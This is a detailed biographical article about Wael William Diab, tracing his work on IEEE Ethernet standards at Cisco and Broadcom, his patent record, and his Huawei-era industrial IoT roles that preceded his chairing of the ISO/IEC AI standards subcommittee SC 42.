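# Wael William Diab: from Ethernet engineer to chair of the international AI standards committee

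## Stanford, Cisco and the first Ethernet standards, to about 2006

Wael William Diab is an electrical engineer who chairs SC 42, the subcommittee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. SC 42 is part of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, international bodies that publish most general and electrotechnical standards. JTC 1 appointed Diab when it set up SC 42 in 2017, and ISO says his current term runs to the end of 2027.

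The post matters because the committee's documents can affect many industries and countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 75 national standards bodies taking part and more than 800 experts. SC 42 also has the task of guiding other ISO and IEC committees on AI in their own fields, including health care and finance. A definition or audit requirement that SC 42 approves can later be used in hospital software or bank procedures in dozens of countries. Diab learned committee work in a different branch of engineering, on Ethernet cables and sockets.

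### Who votes on a standard

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification that lets products or practices from different organisations work together or be judged by the same criteria. One firm's laptop can exchange data with another firm's network switch, the device that passes traffic between connected machines, because both firms followed the Ethernet standard, IEEE 802.3. The working group that writes the standard, part of the engineering association IEEE, is also called IEEE 802.3.

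Companies pay engineers to sit in such groups for commercial reasons. Buyers spend more freely on equipment that does not tie them to one supplier, so a shared specification can open a market that no single firm could. A firm whose own design resembles the final text also avoids a redesign. Firms can also earn income by licensing patents on inventions that are impossible to avoid when building to a standard. The rules that Robert Grow, then chair of 802.3, showed members in the *IEEE 802.3 Working Group Opening Plenary* (2005) required owners of such patents to promise either not to enforce them or to offer licences free or at reasonable rates without unfair discrimination.

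In 802.3, votes belong to individuals. As Grow explained the rule in 2005, an engineer earned a vote by attending at least 75% of each of two of the last four plenary meetings (an interim meeting could replace one) and kept it partly by answering two of the last three ballots. Technical motions needed 75% of the vote to pass, not counting abstentions.

In ISO and IEC committees, each participating national body has one vote, however many experts it sends, and decides its position at home before the ballot. SC 42 has 49 participating members and 26 observers. Its chair deals with delegations that have instructions, whereas the engineers in an 802.3 meeting are formally free to change their minds during the meeting.

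Participants formally voted as individuals, but their employers paid for their flights. By March 2006, Grow's opening slides (2006) included a reminder that participants should disclose their affiliations when asked. A few months earlier, the governors of IEEE's standards arm had called unduly high participation by one company unacceptable. Diab's own author biography, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, describes his job as "representing Cisco and Broadcom at industry forums like the IEEE".

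### Education and the Cisco years

Diab holds a BS and an MS in electrical engineering and a BA in economics, all from Stanford University, and an MBA with honours from the Wharton School. The biography at AbeBooks and a later profile, ITU's *Wael William Diab*, both list these degrees without dates. The library record for Diab and Frazier's *Ethernet in the first mile* (2006) gives his year of birth as 1976, which would put his first Stanford degrees in the later 1990s. According to the AbeBooks biography, written around 2006, he had over ten years of experience with networking products. If the birth year is correct, those years include some of his time as a student.

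At Cisco Systems, the largest maker of network switches, Diab moved between technical and business roles. The author biography describes Diab as "a key member of the team" that delivered the first Gigabit Ethernet and Power over Ethernet products. It also describes Diab as a key contributor to 802.3ae, the August 2002 standard that raised Ethernet to ten gigabits per second, and 802.3af, the June 2003 standard for Power over Ethernet. It does not say which parts of either standard were Diab's, and an author biography is weak evidence of individual contributions. According to the biography, Diab also sat on Cisco's patent committee and its university research board, championed a shared-fibre research project with the University of New Hampshire, and held more than twelve patents, a number that later passed 137.

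Power over Ethernet sends electricity down the same cable as the data, so a desk phone or wireless access point needs no mains socket. The switch first applies a small test voltage and checks for a resistance of about 25,000 ohms, which only equipment designed to be powered this way has. Without that check, the switch could send power into an old network card. The device can then signal a power class, which the switch uses to decide how much power to reserve.

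The limits of 802.3af follow from a short calculation. A switch port must supply at least 44 volts, and the device may draw up to 0.35 amperes:

- Power leaving the switch: 44 V × 0.35 A = 15.4 W.
- Power lost as heat in the cable, with a worst-case resistance of 20 ohms for the round trip: 0.35² × 20 = 2.45 W.
- Power reaching the device: 15.4 − 2.45 = 12.95 W.

Calculating from the voltage gives the same answer. The cable drops 0.35 × 20 = 7 volts, leaving 37 for the device, and 37 × 0.35 is again 12.95 W. A phone designed to use the full 15.4 W would have worked on a short cable but failed on a long one.

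### Ethernet in the First Mile

The committee record of Diab's work is much fuller for 802.3ah, known as Ethernet in the First Mile. The "first mile" is the line between a home or business and its network provider. By 2000 Ethernet was the dominant network technology inside buildings, but outside them many providers used ATM, a telephone-industry format that cuts data into small fixed-size cells. Their customers' Ethernet traffic therefore had to change format on the way out.

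Lightwave's *Ethernet in the first mile* dates the start of the effort to November 2000, when Ethernet vendors formed a study group inside IEEE. In IEEE's *Broad Market Potential*, the group based its case for a project on analysts' forecasts of more than 40 million subscribers in the United States and 150 million worldwide by 2005. At its second meeting, 121 people from 77 companies backed the idea.

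Network Computing's *IEEE Board Approves 802.3ah Standard* lists the original goals as 10 megabits per second over existing telephone wire for 750 metres, and up to a gigabit per second for 10 kilometres over fibre, either dedicated to one customer or shared among several. The task force, the subgroup of 802.3 that wrote the standard, later added remote management. Its chair, Howard Frazier, had earlier led the groups that wrote the Fast Ethernet and Gigabit Ethernet standards.

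Copper telephone wire carries less data the longer it gets, and the task force ended up with two specifications for it. 10PASS-TS runs Ethernet over VDSL, a fast, short-range form of digital subscriber line. 2BASE-TL uses a slower technology, SHDSL, to go further. The group disagreed so strongly over the long-range choice that in November 2002 it printed that chapter separately and postponed the debate to its January meeting in Vancouver. There it settled on a reach of 2,700 metres, according to Converge Digest's *Agreements Reached on Ethernet in the First Mile (EFM)*.

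The optical specifications cover speeds of 100 and 1,000 megabits per second, over one fibre or a pair. On a single fibre, the two directions use different wavelengths of light. Diab edited this part first.

Homes share one fibre from the provider, which an unpowered splitter divides among them. The task force's objective was to serve at least sixteen homes per fibre. Every home receives all the data the provider sends and keeps only what is addressed to it. Data going back would collide if two homes transmitted at the same time, so each home sends a REPORT message with the amount of data it has waiting, and the provider's equipment replies with a GATE message granting a time slot. Each home's laser therefore transmits in bursts, and the provider's receiver has to adjust to a new signal each time.

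The group disagreed about how tightly to specify those adjustments. Simon's *Task Force Minutes* (2002) records a November 2002 motion to leave the operating values to manufacturers. The vote was 50 to 15 in favor (77%) among everyone present and 41 to 15 (73%) among qualified 802.3 voters. The motion failed because technical motions needed 75% in both counts.

A provider needs to find a fault without sending a technician to the house. The task force had to decide whether to send the management messages that do this in a separate channel, in the preamble (the bits that announce each Ethernet frame), or in frames of their own. In a March 2002 poll of the task force, 40 people leaned towards frames, 32 towards the preamble and one towards a channel (IEEE, 2002). In the same poll, 43 people rated their understanding of the proposals as low, more than chose high or medium. Two months later the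 qualified voters adopted frames by 46 to 10 (IEEE minutes, May 2002).

The contents list in Lavoisier's *Ethernet in the First Mile Access for Everyone* includes nine technologies and fourteen port types in the finished standard. Converge Digest reported that the industry alliance behind the project thought the standard might have the largest scope of any in IEEE 802. The alliance existed to promote the technology and Diab sat on its board, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but fourteen port types is a lot for one standard.

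### From optics editor to editor-in-chief

Diab's first office in the project, chief optics editor, dates from 19 October 2001. The biography says he was "elected". The minutes, IEEE (2001), record a single motion approving four appointments, including Diab's, by 67 votes to none.

An editor in such a group turns its decisions into text that engineers can build from. Members file numbered comments on each draft, and the editors propose an answer to every comment before the next meeting. At the meeting, members accept, alter or reject those answers, then vote to instruct the editors to produce the next draft from the recorded results. The editors may not change the technical content on their own.

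By September 2002 Diab was leading a team of six optics editors from six companies, including Infineon, Corning and Agilent. The first draft had drawn over 200 comments on optics alone. In *802.3 ah Optics Track* (2002), Diab asked members to split compound comments, give page and line numbers, and propose a remedy: "Please don't put questions to us in your remedy". A poll that autumn on how to label the two ends of a link had split opinion among seven options. In November Diab presented a naming scheme for the optical ports, which passed 74 to 0.

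Frazier had been acting editor-in-chief of the whole standard. Diab held that post by the January 2003 meeting, so he took over in the last months of 2002. Diab, the optics editor, was now responsible for all the tracks, including copper and shared fibre, where other people were the specialists.

The *Editorial Report* (2003) that Diab gave at that meeting lists 713 comments on draft 1.2, including 296 on shared fibre and 158 on optics. About half were editorial, and 66 were of the most serious type, a technical objection that the commenter insists on having resolved. Four of the 713 remained open. The timetable allowed five days between publishing the resolved comments and issuing draft 1.3, and four weeks for members to read it. Diab also had to renumber several chapters because two other Ethernet projects needed numbers 54 and 55.

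In June 2003 Diab moved to reject one comment, and IEEE recorded a vote of 50 to 6 among those present, with 19 abstaining. By July the draft had 32 chapters and annexes, 19 of them new, according to Diab's *Editorial Closing Report* (2003). The task force voted 88 to 0 to send the draft to the full 802.3 working group for a 38-day ballot.

The last stage was the sponsor ballot, in which a wider pool of IEEE standards members votes. After each round the editors revise the draft and recirculate it, and voters may change their votes. The task force's final report, IEEE (2004), gives the results of all four rounds, for which it had sent out 99 ballots:

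| Draft | Closed (2004) | For | Against | Abstained | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5 January | 54 | 20 | 6 | 73.0% |
| 3.1 | 3 March | 63 | 18 | 5 | 77.8% |
| 3.2 | 10 April | 73 | 7 | 6 | 91.3% |
| 3.3 | 7 May | 76 | 4 | 6 | 95.0% |

The first ballot round on 802.3ah fell two votes short of the required 75%. The third drew 2,135 comments, 1,770 of them from one voter. About twenty people met in Santa Clara for two days and answered them all, changing very little in the draft. A conference call on 12 May dealt with the last three comments without changing the text. The IEEE-SA Standards Board approved the standard unanimously on 24 June 2004, and IEEE published it on 7 September.

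It is hard to say how much of the rise from 73% to 95% was due to Diab. Frazier was the chair, and the heads of the four tracks brokered most of the technical compromises. But as editor-in-chief, Diab was responsible for the document that every objection concerned, and for getting answers that engineers from rival companies would accept. This is the closest thing to a committee chair's work on record from his Cisco years.

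### The book, and the move to Broadcom

Diab and Frazier then wrote a guide to the standard, *Ethernet in the First Mile: Access for Everyone*. IEEE's *Ethernet in the First Mile* page gives the publication date as 30 March 2006, and the library record also gives 2006. Lavoisier lists January 2010, which is probably the date of a later printing. Unlike the standard itself, the book explains why the task force made its choices, though Diab and Frazier had every reason to think those choices sound. Six of the fourteen chapters cover fibre and two cover copper.

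By the time it came out, Diab had left Cisco for Broadcom, a maker of chips for network equipment. He most likely moved in late 2005. The programme of a Power over Ethernet meeting on 10–12 January 2006 lists him under Broadcom (IEEE, 2006), which is solid evidence that he had moved by then. Grow's slides of 14 November 2005 still give a Cisco address for him, but this is weaker evidence because officer lists could be badly out of date. IEEE slides from November 2006 give the Cisco address again, five months after Diab (2006) had signed a message to the task force's mailing list as Broadcom's director of marketing.

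Diab was secretary of the whole 802.3 working group by March 2005 (IEEE, 2005), and he kept the position when he changed employers.

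## Broadcom and the leadership of the Ethernet working group, about 2006 to 2013

At Broadcom, Diab moved from marketing into technical strategy, though the date of the move is unknown. He was director of marketing in June 2006. By October 2011 he was a senior technical director in the office of the chief technology officer, according to Electronic Specifier's *Broadcom Engineer Named Winner of 2011 TechAmerica Innovator Award for Green Tech* (2011), which reproduces a Broadcom press release. According to the 2013 ITU profile, he set technical strategy for the company's Infrastructure and Networking Group. Throughout these years he also held office in the 802.3 working group.

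### Elections without an opponent

The chair of 802.3 appoints the secretary, but the members elect the vice-chair. In March 2008 Robert Grow decided not to stand again as chair. David Law, the vice-chair, stood to replace Grow, and Diab stood to replace Law. Candidates had to declare by the opening session on Monday, and nobody else did. On Thursday 20 March, Diab handed the minute-taking to a colleague and left the room with Law. Two members spoke in favor of the pair, and the voters elected Diab by 98 to 0, according to the minutes from IEEE 802.3 (2008).

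The better-known result, 75 to 0, is from Diab's re-election on 18 March 2010, when he was again the only nominee. The minutes (IEEE 802.3, 2010) show that he first ran the vote on Law, who won 70 to 0, and then left the room while the members voted on Diab.

Working group elections are sometimes contested. Jeffree reported in *802-1 officer election* that three candidates ran for vice-chair of the sister group 802.1, and that Paul Congdon won the second round by 16 votes to 15. In 802.3, officers tended to move up from one post to the next. Law was vice-chair before he was chair, Diab was secretary before he was vice-chair, and Adam Healey later followed Diab through both posts. Diab's 75 to 0 vote is therefore good evidence that nobody objected to him, but little evidence of how he would have done against a rival.

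Regular elections take place at the first plenary meeting of each even-numbered year. Diab was still vice-chair in July 2012, so he most likely won a third term that March.

### Repairing the standard

Engineers find mistakes in a published standard when they try to build products from it. In 802.3 they can file a maintenance request, and a small task force decides whether to correct the text. Law ran this task force when he was vice-chair, and then Diab took over.

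Much of the work is very detailed. In March 2009, one request concerned the word "UTP" (unshielded twisted pair, the ordinary kind of network cable) in a list of objectives for 100-megabit Ethernet. Diab (2009), in *IEEE 802.3 Maintenance Task Force*, recorded a poll on deleting the word, with one person in favor, seven against and thirteen abstaining. A proposal to keep the word and add a footnote marker got nine votes to one, with eleven abstentions, which Diab recorded as consensus.

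The task force also answered readers who asked what a passage of the standard meant. Its answers could explain the text but not change it, and the person asking had to give at least two possible readings. In March 2010 someone asked how accurately 10-gigabit copper equipment had to follow a table of power reductions. Diab proposed a reply that began "The standard is unambiguous" and cited the relevant sentence. The working group accepted the reply by 33 to 1, with 13 abstentions.

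The largest maintenance job of these years was 802.3bh, a revision of the whole standard. Since the 2008 edition, IEEE had published eight amendments and one set of corrections as separate documents. Their subjects included 40- and 100-gigabit Ethernet, higher-power Power over Ethernet and energy saving. An engineer who wanted the current rule on some point might have to check the 2008 text against several later documents. The revision merged everything into one text, along with 27 outstanding maintenance requests.

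Diab was chair of the project, its chief editor, and the editor of three of its six sections. Pete Anslow, Marek Hajduczenia and Valerie Maguire edited the rest. Diab (2012), in *IEEE 802.3 Maintenance Task Force*, gives the results of the first three rounds of the sponsor ballot, which had a pool of 170 voters:

| Draft | Closed (2012) | For | Against | Abstained | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
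| 3.0 | 3 February | 106 | 11 | 11 | 152 |
| 3.1 | 1 May | 122 | 9 | 11 | 42 |
| 3.2 | 13 June | 125 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Approval was above 90% from the start, whereas Ethernet in the First Mile had started at 73%. This was to be expected, since a revision mostly repeats text that members have already approved. The difficulties were the volume of material and the schedule. IEEE's Standards Board was due to meet in August, and the deadline for submissions was 20 July, three days after the task force met in San Diego. The board allowed a ballot to finish after the deadline if it had opened before then, so Diab planned a fifteen-day round, described in his slides as "final (hopefully!)", to open on 18 July.

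In his slides, Diab also reserved the right to limit each person to two turns of two minutes, with priority for people who had not yet spoken. Speakers had to address the chair, not each other, and anyone who repeatedly broke that rule would lose the chance to speak. These were strict rules for a small meeting, in which only seven people voted on sending the revision forward, all in favor. The full working group then passed a motion from Diab's task force by 92 to 0, with nine abstentions (IEEE 802.3 (2012)).

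The Standards Board approved the revision on 30 August 2012, and IEEE published it on 28 December. According to Diab's *Overview of IEEE Standards Education and Emerging Ethernet Standards* (2013), it ran to more than 3,600 pages in six volumes.

Diab's work for 802.3 also brought him into contact with JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that would later create SC 42, nearly a decade before he became SC 42's chair. In February 2008 he and Law attended a meeting of JTC 1's working group on cabling. A year later Diab drafted a letter to SC 6, another JTC 1 subcommittee, about the 2000 international edition of the Ethernet standard. He called the edition obsolete and suggested that SC 6 review its status. He added that 802.3 did not expect to submit any more versions to ISO and IEC, because an existing agreement already gave its work enough international recognition.

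### Energy Efficient Ethernet

Most network links are idle most of the time. Older copper Ethernet links at 100 megabits per second and above kept transmitting anyway, because the two ends needed a constant signal to stay synchronized. The network connection of an office computer left on overnight could therefore use nearly as much power as it did during a large download.

The 802.3az standard, Energy Efficient Ethernet, lets the link rest:

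1. When a device has nothing to send, it signals to the other end that it is going to sleep.
2. It then switches off most of its transmitting circuits.
3. At intervals it sends a short refresh signal, so that the receiver can keep its timing and its corrections for the cable up to date.
4. When new data arrives, it sends a wake signal, waits a fixed time for the other end to get ready, and then transmits.

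On a fast link, changing state can take much longer than sending the data. A full-sized frame of 1,500 bytes is 12,000 bits, which a gigabit link sends in 12 microseconds. The link takes about 182 microseconds to go to sleep and about 16.5 to wake. Waking, sending one frame and going back to sleep therefore takes about 16.5 + 12 + 182 = 210.5 microseconds, of which sending the data accounts for less than 6%.

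Suppose the link is 1% busy, so that a frame arrives every 1,200 microseconds. If the equipment draws roughly full power while it changes state, and if we ignore the refresh signals, grouping frames makes a large difference:

- **One frame at a time:** the link is up for 210.5 of every 1,200 microseconds, or 17.5% of the time.
- **Ten frames at a time:** it is up for 16.5 + 120 + 182 = 318.5 of every 12,000 microseconds, or 2.7% of the time.

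Sending frames in groups adds delay, because the first frame in each group has to wait almost 11 milliseconds for the other nine. That hardly matters for email, but it could be too long for a machine controller. The standard defines the signals, but equipment makers decide when a link sleeps and how long it holds data back, so two products can both follow 802.3az and save quite different amounts of energy.

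Mike Bennett and Bruce Nordman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory started work on the standard with Ken Christensen of the University of South Florida, according to Berkeley Lab. Bennett chaired the task force and received an IEEE award for it. Diab, who was vice-chair of the parent working group, did not lead the project, but at the March 2010 meeting he moved a motion that reserved an identifying number for its messages. The same meeting voted 54 to 1 to seek permission for the sponsor ballot. IEEE published the standard on 27 October 2010, according to Diab's *IEEE 802.3 State of the Standard* (2011).

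### The 2011 award

Diab's own leading role was in developing Broadcom's products. On 11 October 2011 the trade association TechAmerica gave him its Innovator Award for green technology, one of nine categories that year, for leading the development of Broadcom's Energy Efficient Networking range. The range included chips that used the new standard.

Broadcom claimed in its release that the range went "beyond" 802.3az and saved 70 percent or more of the energy per port. The release does not give the baseline or the traffic level, and the example above shows how much the traffic level matters. Broadcom also claimed that its products could cut carbon dioxide emissions in the United States by up to 2.85 million metric tons. Berkeley Lab estimated that the standard itself would save the country 5 terawatt-hours a year once fully deployed there. The two figures match if generating each kilowatt-hour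 emits 0.57 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is close to the American average at the time. Broadcom may therefore have been quoting the saving from everyone's use of the standard, including in competitors' chips.

Later descriptions of the award are less precise. The ITU profile says it recognized "Energy Efficient Ethernet Networking solutions", which a reader could easily take to mean the standard. It also says Diab "was recognized by the David Packard Medal of Achievement and Innovator Awards", the name of the whole event. Diab won an Innovator Award there, not the medal.

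### How many patents?

The patent count in Diab's biographies rises steeply, from more than 12 in about 2006 to over 885 in 2024. Broadcom listed 65 issued US patents and more than 250 pending applications for him in 2011, and his ITU profile listed over 137 issued US patents in 2013. By 2018, the count in his biographies was over 875.

Patent Leaderboard, a database of US patents, lists 390 with Diab as an inventor. Broadcom owns 343 of them and Cisco owns 16. Another 29 belong to companies of Avago, the chipmaker that bought Broadcom in 2016 and took its name. That leaves two, so hardly any can come from Diab's time at Huawei.

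The figures up to 2013 fit the database well. The patent office often takes years to grant a patent, and it issued about 250 of Diab's after the 2013 profile, roughly as many as he had pending in 2011. It issued the most recent in May 2024, more than ten years after he left the Ethernet post.

The gap of almost 500 between the database and the later biographies is harder to explain. The biographies' totals may include pending applications, or patents that other countries granted for the same inventions. They may also include both the application and the granted patent for each invention. The US patent office usually publishes both, so 390 patents would become nearly 780 documents before adding any from abroad. The method behind the biographies' totals is unknown, so 390 issued US patents is the safer figure.

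Even 390 patents may cover fewer than 390 separate inventions, because a company can file follow-up applications that claim further aspects of an earlier one, and each can become a patent. The 25 newest entries have only 17 different titles, and four are called "Multi-level video processing within a vehicular communication network". All 25 name at least one other inventor, but Diab is the sole inventor on many other patents. Patent Leaderboard lists no co-inventor for seven of 25 patents that the office issued between November 2014 and April 2015.

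Several of Diab's patents deal with problems that the Ethernet standards left to manufacturers. One from January 2015, with Eric Spada, is for "enabling energy efficient ethernet networks with time-sensitive protocols" and addresses the conflict between sleep and delay in the example above. Another from the same day, in Diab's name alone, covers equipment that adjusts itself when Power over Ethernet heats its magnetic components. A 2018 patent covers sending power to devices in a car over a single pair of wires.

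Two of Diab's patents, from February 2015 and March 2018, are titled "Automotive neural network", which is weak evidence of any work on AI. "Neural" here quite possibly compares a car's wiring to a nervous system. Diab's co-inventor on both, Mehmet Tazebay, also shares a patent with him on waking up a form of gigabit Ethernet designed for cars. No other title among Diab's 25 newest patents suggests AI.

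### Roles across IEEE

Diab also joined three bodies with responsibilities well beyond Ethernet, all three listed in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Senior Member Named Winner of 2011 TechAmerica Innovator Award for Green Tech*.

The Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE-SA) decides whether a new project may start and whether a finished standard may be published. Some of its committees check each proposal first, and others handle patents and procedure. Diab was a member of the board in both October 2011 and April 2013, so he was probably on it when it approved his own revision of 802.3 in August 2012.

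The Corporate Advisory Group advises IEEE-SA on what companies need from standards and supports projects in which each member company has one vote. Diab won election to the group and was its vice-chair by 2013. The role gave him experience with a voting system closer to SC 42's than to 802.3's.

The Standards Education Committee tries to get standards into university courses. Diab, an ordinary member, described its work at a workshop in Kyoto in April 2013. He argued that working engineers use standards almost every day but most students hardly encounter them. The committee offered grants of $500 to students and $300 to their faculty advisers for projects that applied a standard, and it was piloting internships in India.

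### Leaving the vice-chair's post

Diab was still vice-chair at the Geneva plenary of 15–18 July 2013. The agenda included his presentation on IEEE-SA's Internet of Things groups (IEEE 802.3, 2013, minutes). Law stood in as chair of the maintenance meeting in early September (Healey, 2013, *IEEE 802.3 Maintenance Task Force*). On 30 September, Law sent the committee above 802.3 a message headed "IEEE 802.3 Vice-chair" (IEEE 802, *Thread Index*). Healey attended that committee's meeting as vice-chair the next day (D'Ambrosia, 2013). Diab's term therefore ended between 18 July and 1 October 2013, a few months before the next regular election.

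Healey's appointment was temporary. Law explained in his opening slides for the November plenary that the rules required an election for a vacated office as soon as practical. The members voted 91 to 0 to hold one that week, and Healey, who was unopposed, won 118 to 0. Law thanked Diab for his support and contribution, and the attendees applauded (IEEE 802.3, 2013).

The minutes do not record a reason for Diab's departure. His move to Huawei around that time is the most likely explanation, but probably not the whole explanation, because he had kept his position in 802.3 when he moved from Cisco to Broadcom.

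## Huawei and standards for the Internet of Things, about 2013 to 2018

Diab joined Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, between July 2013 and July 2016. IEEE 802.3's *Attendance and Affiliation Sheet* (2013) still lists Broadcom as both his employer and his affiliation at the Geneva meeting of July 2013. The affiliation is better evidence because attendees had to declare one to get credit for a meeting, whereas the employer column could be years out of date. For one Huawei representative, it still lists Nortel Networks, which had gone bankrupt in 2009. The earliest known dated document that shows Diab at Huawei is a set of slides from July 2016.

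He probably moved to Huawei near the start of that period. IEEE 802.3 (2014) credited him with attending only the Geneva meeting out of nine held between July 2013 and October 2014, and his later biographies mention no employer between Broadcom and Huawei. Huawei had plenty of Ethernet engineers, with 15 people affiliated with it at the Geneva meeting alone. Diab's first job at Huawei is unknown. He was a senior director by July 2017 and still had that title in May 2018.

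His documented work at Huawei was on the Internet of Things (IoT), physical objects fitted with sensors and connected to networks. He had some background in it, having given his Ethernet colleagues in Geneva a presentation on the IEEE Standards Association's IoT groups.

### From one technology to many organisations

In the Ethernet group, Diab's task was to make the equipment at the two ends of a cable work together. A factory with good Ethernet throughout may still be unable to combine the data from its robots, power meters and accounting software, because each supplier uses its own format. In July 2017 Diab presented a survey in which 70% of respondents called interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, the biggest challenge for the industrial internet. Another 14% chose security, and only 3% chose connectivity, the problem he had spent his earlier career on. His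 slides, *Industrial Internet Consortium Overview & Testbed Update* (Diab, 2017), do not give the number of respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The Industrial Internet Consortium started in March 2014 to promote IoT in factories, energy and transport. It was a programme of the Object Management Group, a software standards association, and by March 2018 it had more than 250 members in 31 countries. Its members drew up a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts of an industrial system and how they connect. They compared existing standards with the plan and, because the consortium did not write standards itself, sent any missing requirements to organisations that could.

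Members also ran testbeds, in which companies tried out equipment together under realistic conditions. Huawei and InterDigital, an American wireless technology company, wanted to use one to show that their IoT platforms could exchange data, even though both platforms already followed oneM2M, an international standard for connecting devices. Diab presented the project at oneM2M's industry day.

His offices in the consortium accumulated quickly:

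| Date | Offices |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Co-chair of the Industrial Analytics Task Group |
| July 2017 | Chair of the Liaison and Technology Working Groups and the Industrial Analytics Task Group; alternate member of the steering committee |
| February 2018 | Chair of the Liaison Working Group and the Industrial AI Task Group; member of the steering committee |
| May 2018 | Secretary of the steering committee; chair of the Liaison and Technology Working Groups and of the Industrial AI and Global Event Series Task Groups |

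Diab shared at least three of these chairs, which is easy to miss in his biographies. Stephen Mellor and Gary Stuebing chaired the liaison group with him in February 2018. K. Eric Harper, a software architect at the engineering company ABB, co-chaired the technology and AI groups with him in May 2018.

In March 2018, Diab was elected secretary of the Industrial Internet Consortium's steering committee, and Dirk Slama of Bosch was elected chair for two years. The consortium announced the winners without vote counts, so it is unclear whether Diab had an opponent. The committee also included people from GE, IBM, SAP and Fujitsu. Diab represented Huawei on the committee, whereas in the Ethernet group he had formally voted as an individual.

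### What a liaison involves

A liaison is a formal arrangement for two standards or industry bodies to exchange drafts and comments. In July 2017 the consortium had more than 24 liaisons, with another 36 in preparation. By March 2018 it had 36 in force.

For each proposed link, Diab's group first judged what the consortium would gain and which of its technical teams would benefit. It then drafted an agreement, with a legal review if necessary. The agreement could list the subjects for collaboration and each side's commitments. The steering committee decided whether to approve it. After that, the liaison group handled communication with the partner.

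Diab returned to IEEE through one of these links. IEEE 802.24 is an advisory group on how network standards apply in particular fields, such as electricity grids. In July 2016 he gave the group its first report from the consortium, in slides titled *IIC Liaison Report to 802.24* (2016). He announced that the liaison had been approved, described the consortium, and listed its recent and upcoming meetings. He then went into more detail on the analytics group that he co-chaired, including its charter and timetable. He ended by asking whether members wanted more or less detail and how often they would like a report.

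Diab began by asking 802.24 only for feedback on the report. He gave the group no draft to review and no requirement to meet. Its engineers now knew what the consortium was planning and had someone to ask about it.

Later liaison work included joint events, such as a panel with the OSGi Alliance that Diab moderated in Helsinki on 24 May 2018. The alliance wrote specifications for building software from interchangeable modules. One of the six panellists, Kai Hackbarth of Bosch, sat on the alliance's board and chaired an open-source task group inside Diab's liaison group, so he could explain each organisation to the other, as Diab could at 802.24.

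Some of the consortium's partners were close to governments. Diab's *Building the IIoT Ecosystem and IIAF*, a presentation from February 2018, includes a memorandum signed in November 2016 with CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, on the same day as a meeting with a vice-minister. A joint workshop on data analysis in Beijing in June 2017 drew about 200 people from more than 100 organisations. The consortium also signed an agreement with a Japanese manufacturing association in April 2017. It is unclear how much of this Diab negotiated himself, but dealing with national institutions was closer to ISO and IEC committee work than anything he had done as an Ethernet editor.

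### JTC 1's IoT groups

JTC 1 began its own IoT programme before Diab joined Huawei. In November 2012 it set up a special working group with Sangkeun Yoo of Korea as convenor. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SWG 5 Internet of Things* (2016), the group was meant to find gaps in existing standards and help other committees fill them, not to write its own standards. The group had 14 member countries.

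In November 2014 JTC 1 created Working Group 10, again under Yoo, to write basic IoT standards, including a vocabulary and a reference architecture. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, asked American experts to join the advisory group that would prepare US positions. At the November meeting JTC 1 also set up Working Group 9 on big data, with Wo Chang of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as convenor.

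In May 2016, ISO/IEC JTC 1/WG 10 (2016) asked for nine more months to finish the reference architecture because it had to reconcile contributions from so many experts and standards organisations.

JTC 1 turned the programme into a full subcommittee, SC 41, in November 2016. SC 41, chaired by François Coallier, took over Working Group 10 and an older group on sensor networks. Twelve participating countries sent delegates to its first plenary, in Seoul in May and June 2017. The Industrial Internet Consortium attended as one of three outside organisations, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC41 Internet of Things and digital twin* (2025).

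Diab has no documented office or contribution in any of these groups. Working Group 10 had eleven subgroups between 2015 and 2017, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *WG 10 Internet of Things* (2017) names all their convenors, none of whom is Diab. The recommendations of May 2016 name dozens of experts, including Americans from Microsoft, IBM and NIST, but neither Diab nor anyone else from Huawei. These lists include only people with tasks, so Diab could have attended without appearing in them. For SC 41's plenaries, JTC 1 published only the number of participants and the countries and organisations they came from.

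Diab's closest connection to SC 41 is through the consortium. By February 2018, its liaison group had a team for SC 41, led by Erin Bournival and Anish Karmarkar. Diab had some responsibility for the relationship as a chair of the parent group, but that is not evidence that he worked on SC 41's standards.

### The analytics framework

Diab's clearest step from networking towards AI was the Industrial IoT Analytics Framework, which the consortium published in October 2017. In his July 2016 report to 802.24, he had given targets of the third quarter of 2016 for a first release and the second quarter of 2017 for a second. The framework came out almost four months after the second target. *Industrial Analytics* (Diab, Harper and colleagues, 2017), a white paper published in March 2017, supplied parts of it.

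In the framework, "analytics" means turning data into information through systematic analysis, and "industrial analytics" means doing this in industrial IoT systems. There are three main kinds. For a factory pump, descriptive analytics might show that vibration has risen by a fifth since May. Predictive analytics might estimate that a bearing will fail within two weeks. Prescriptive analytics might recommend replacing it during Sunday's shutdown.

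A designer then has to decide whether the analysis should run on the machine itself, on a nearby computer (the "edge") or in a remote data centre (the "cloud"). The framework has a table of factors to consider, including response time, reliability, bandwidth, security, data volume and legal compliance.

Response time alone can determine where the computing should be done. Suppose a cutting machine has to stop within 10 milliseconds of a sensor detecting a broken tool. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes the full 10 milliseconds, leaving no time for computing. A computer in the same building avoids nearly all of that delay, and it keeps working if the outside connection fails.

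Saving bandwidth is often another reason to analyse data on site. If a plant has 500 vibration sensors, each taking 20,000 two-byte readings a second, they produce 160 megabits per second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. Analysing the readings on site and sending only summaries would remove most of that traffic. But comparing identical pumps across forty factories requires bringing at least some data together, and a remote data centre is a convenient place to do it. A company might therefore build a model centrally and run copies of it beside the machines.

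In the framework's chapter on AI and big data, Harper, Diab and their fellow editors presented machine learning, including deep learning, as a new way to model complex equipment from its data. For example, a machine-learning system finds patterns in records of pumps that did and did not fail, so an engineer does not have to write equations for how a pump wears out.

A separate chapter covers how to build and check such models. One method, cross-validation, divides the data into parts and repeatedly trains the model on some parts and tests it on another. This helps reveal whether a model has merely memorised its examples. Another tool, the confusion matrix, is a table that separates correct results from false alarms and missed faults.

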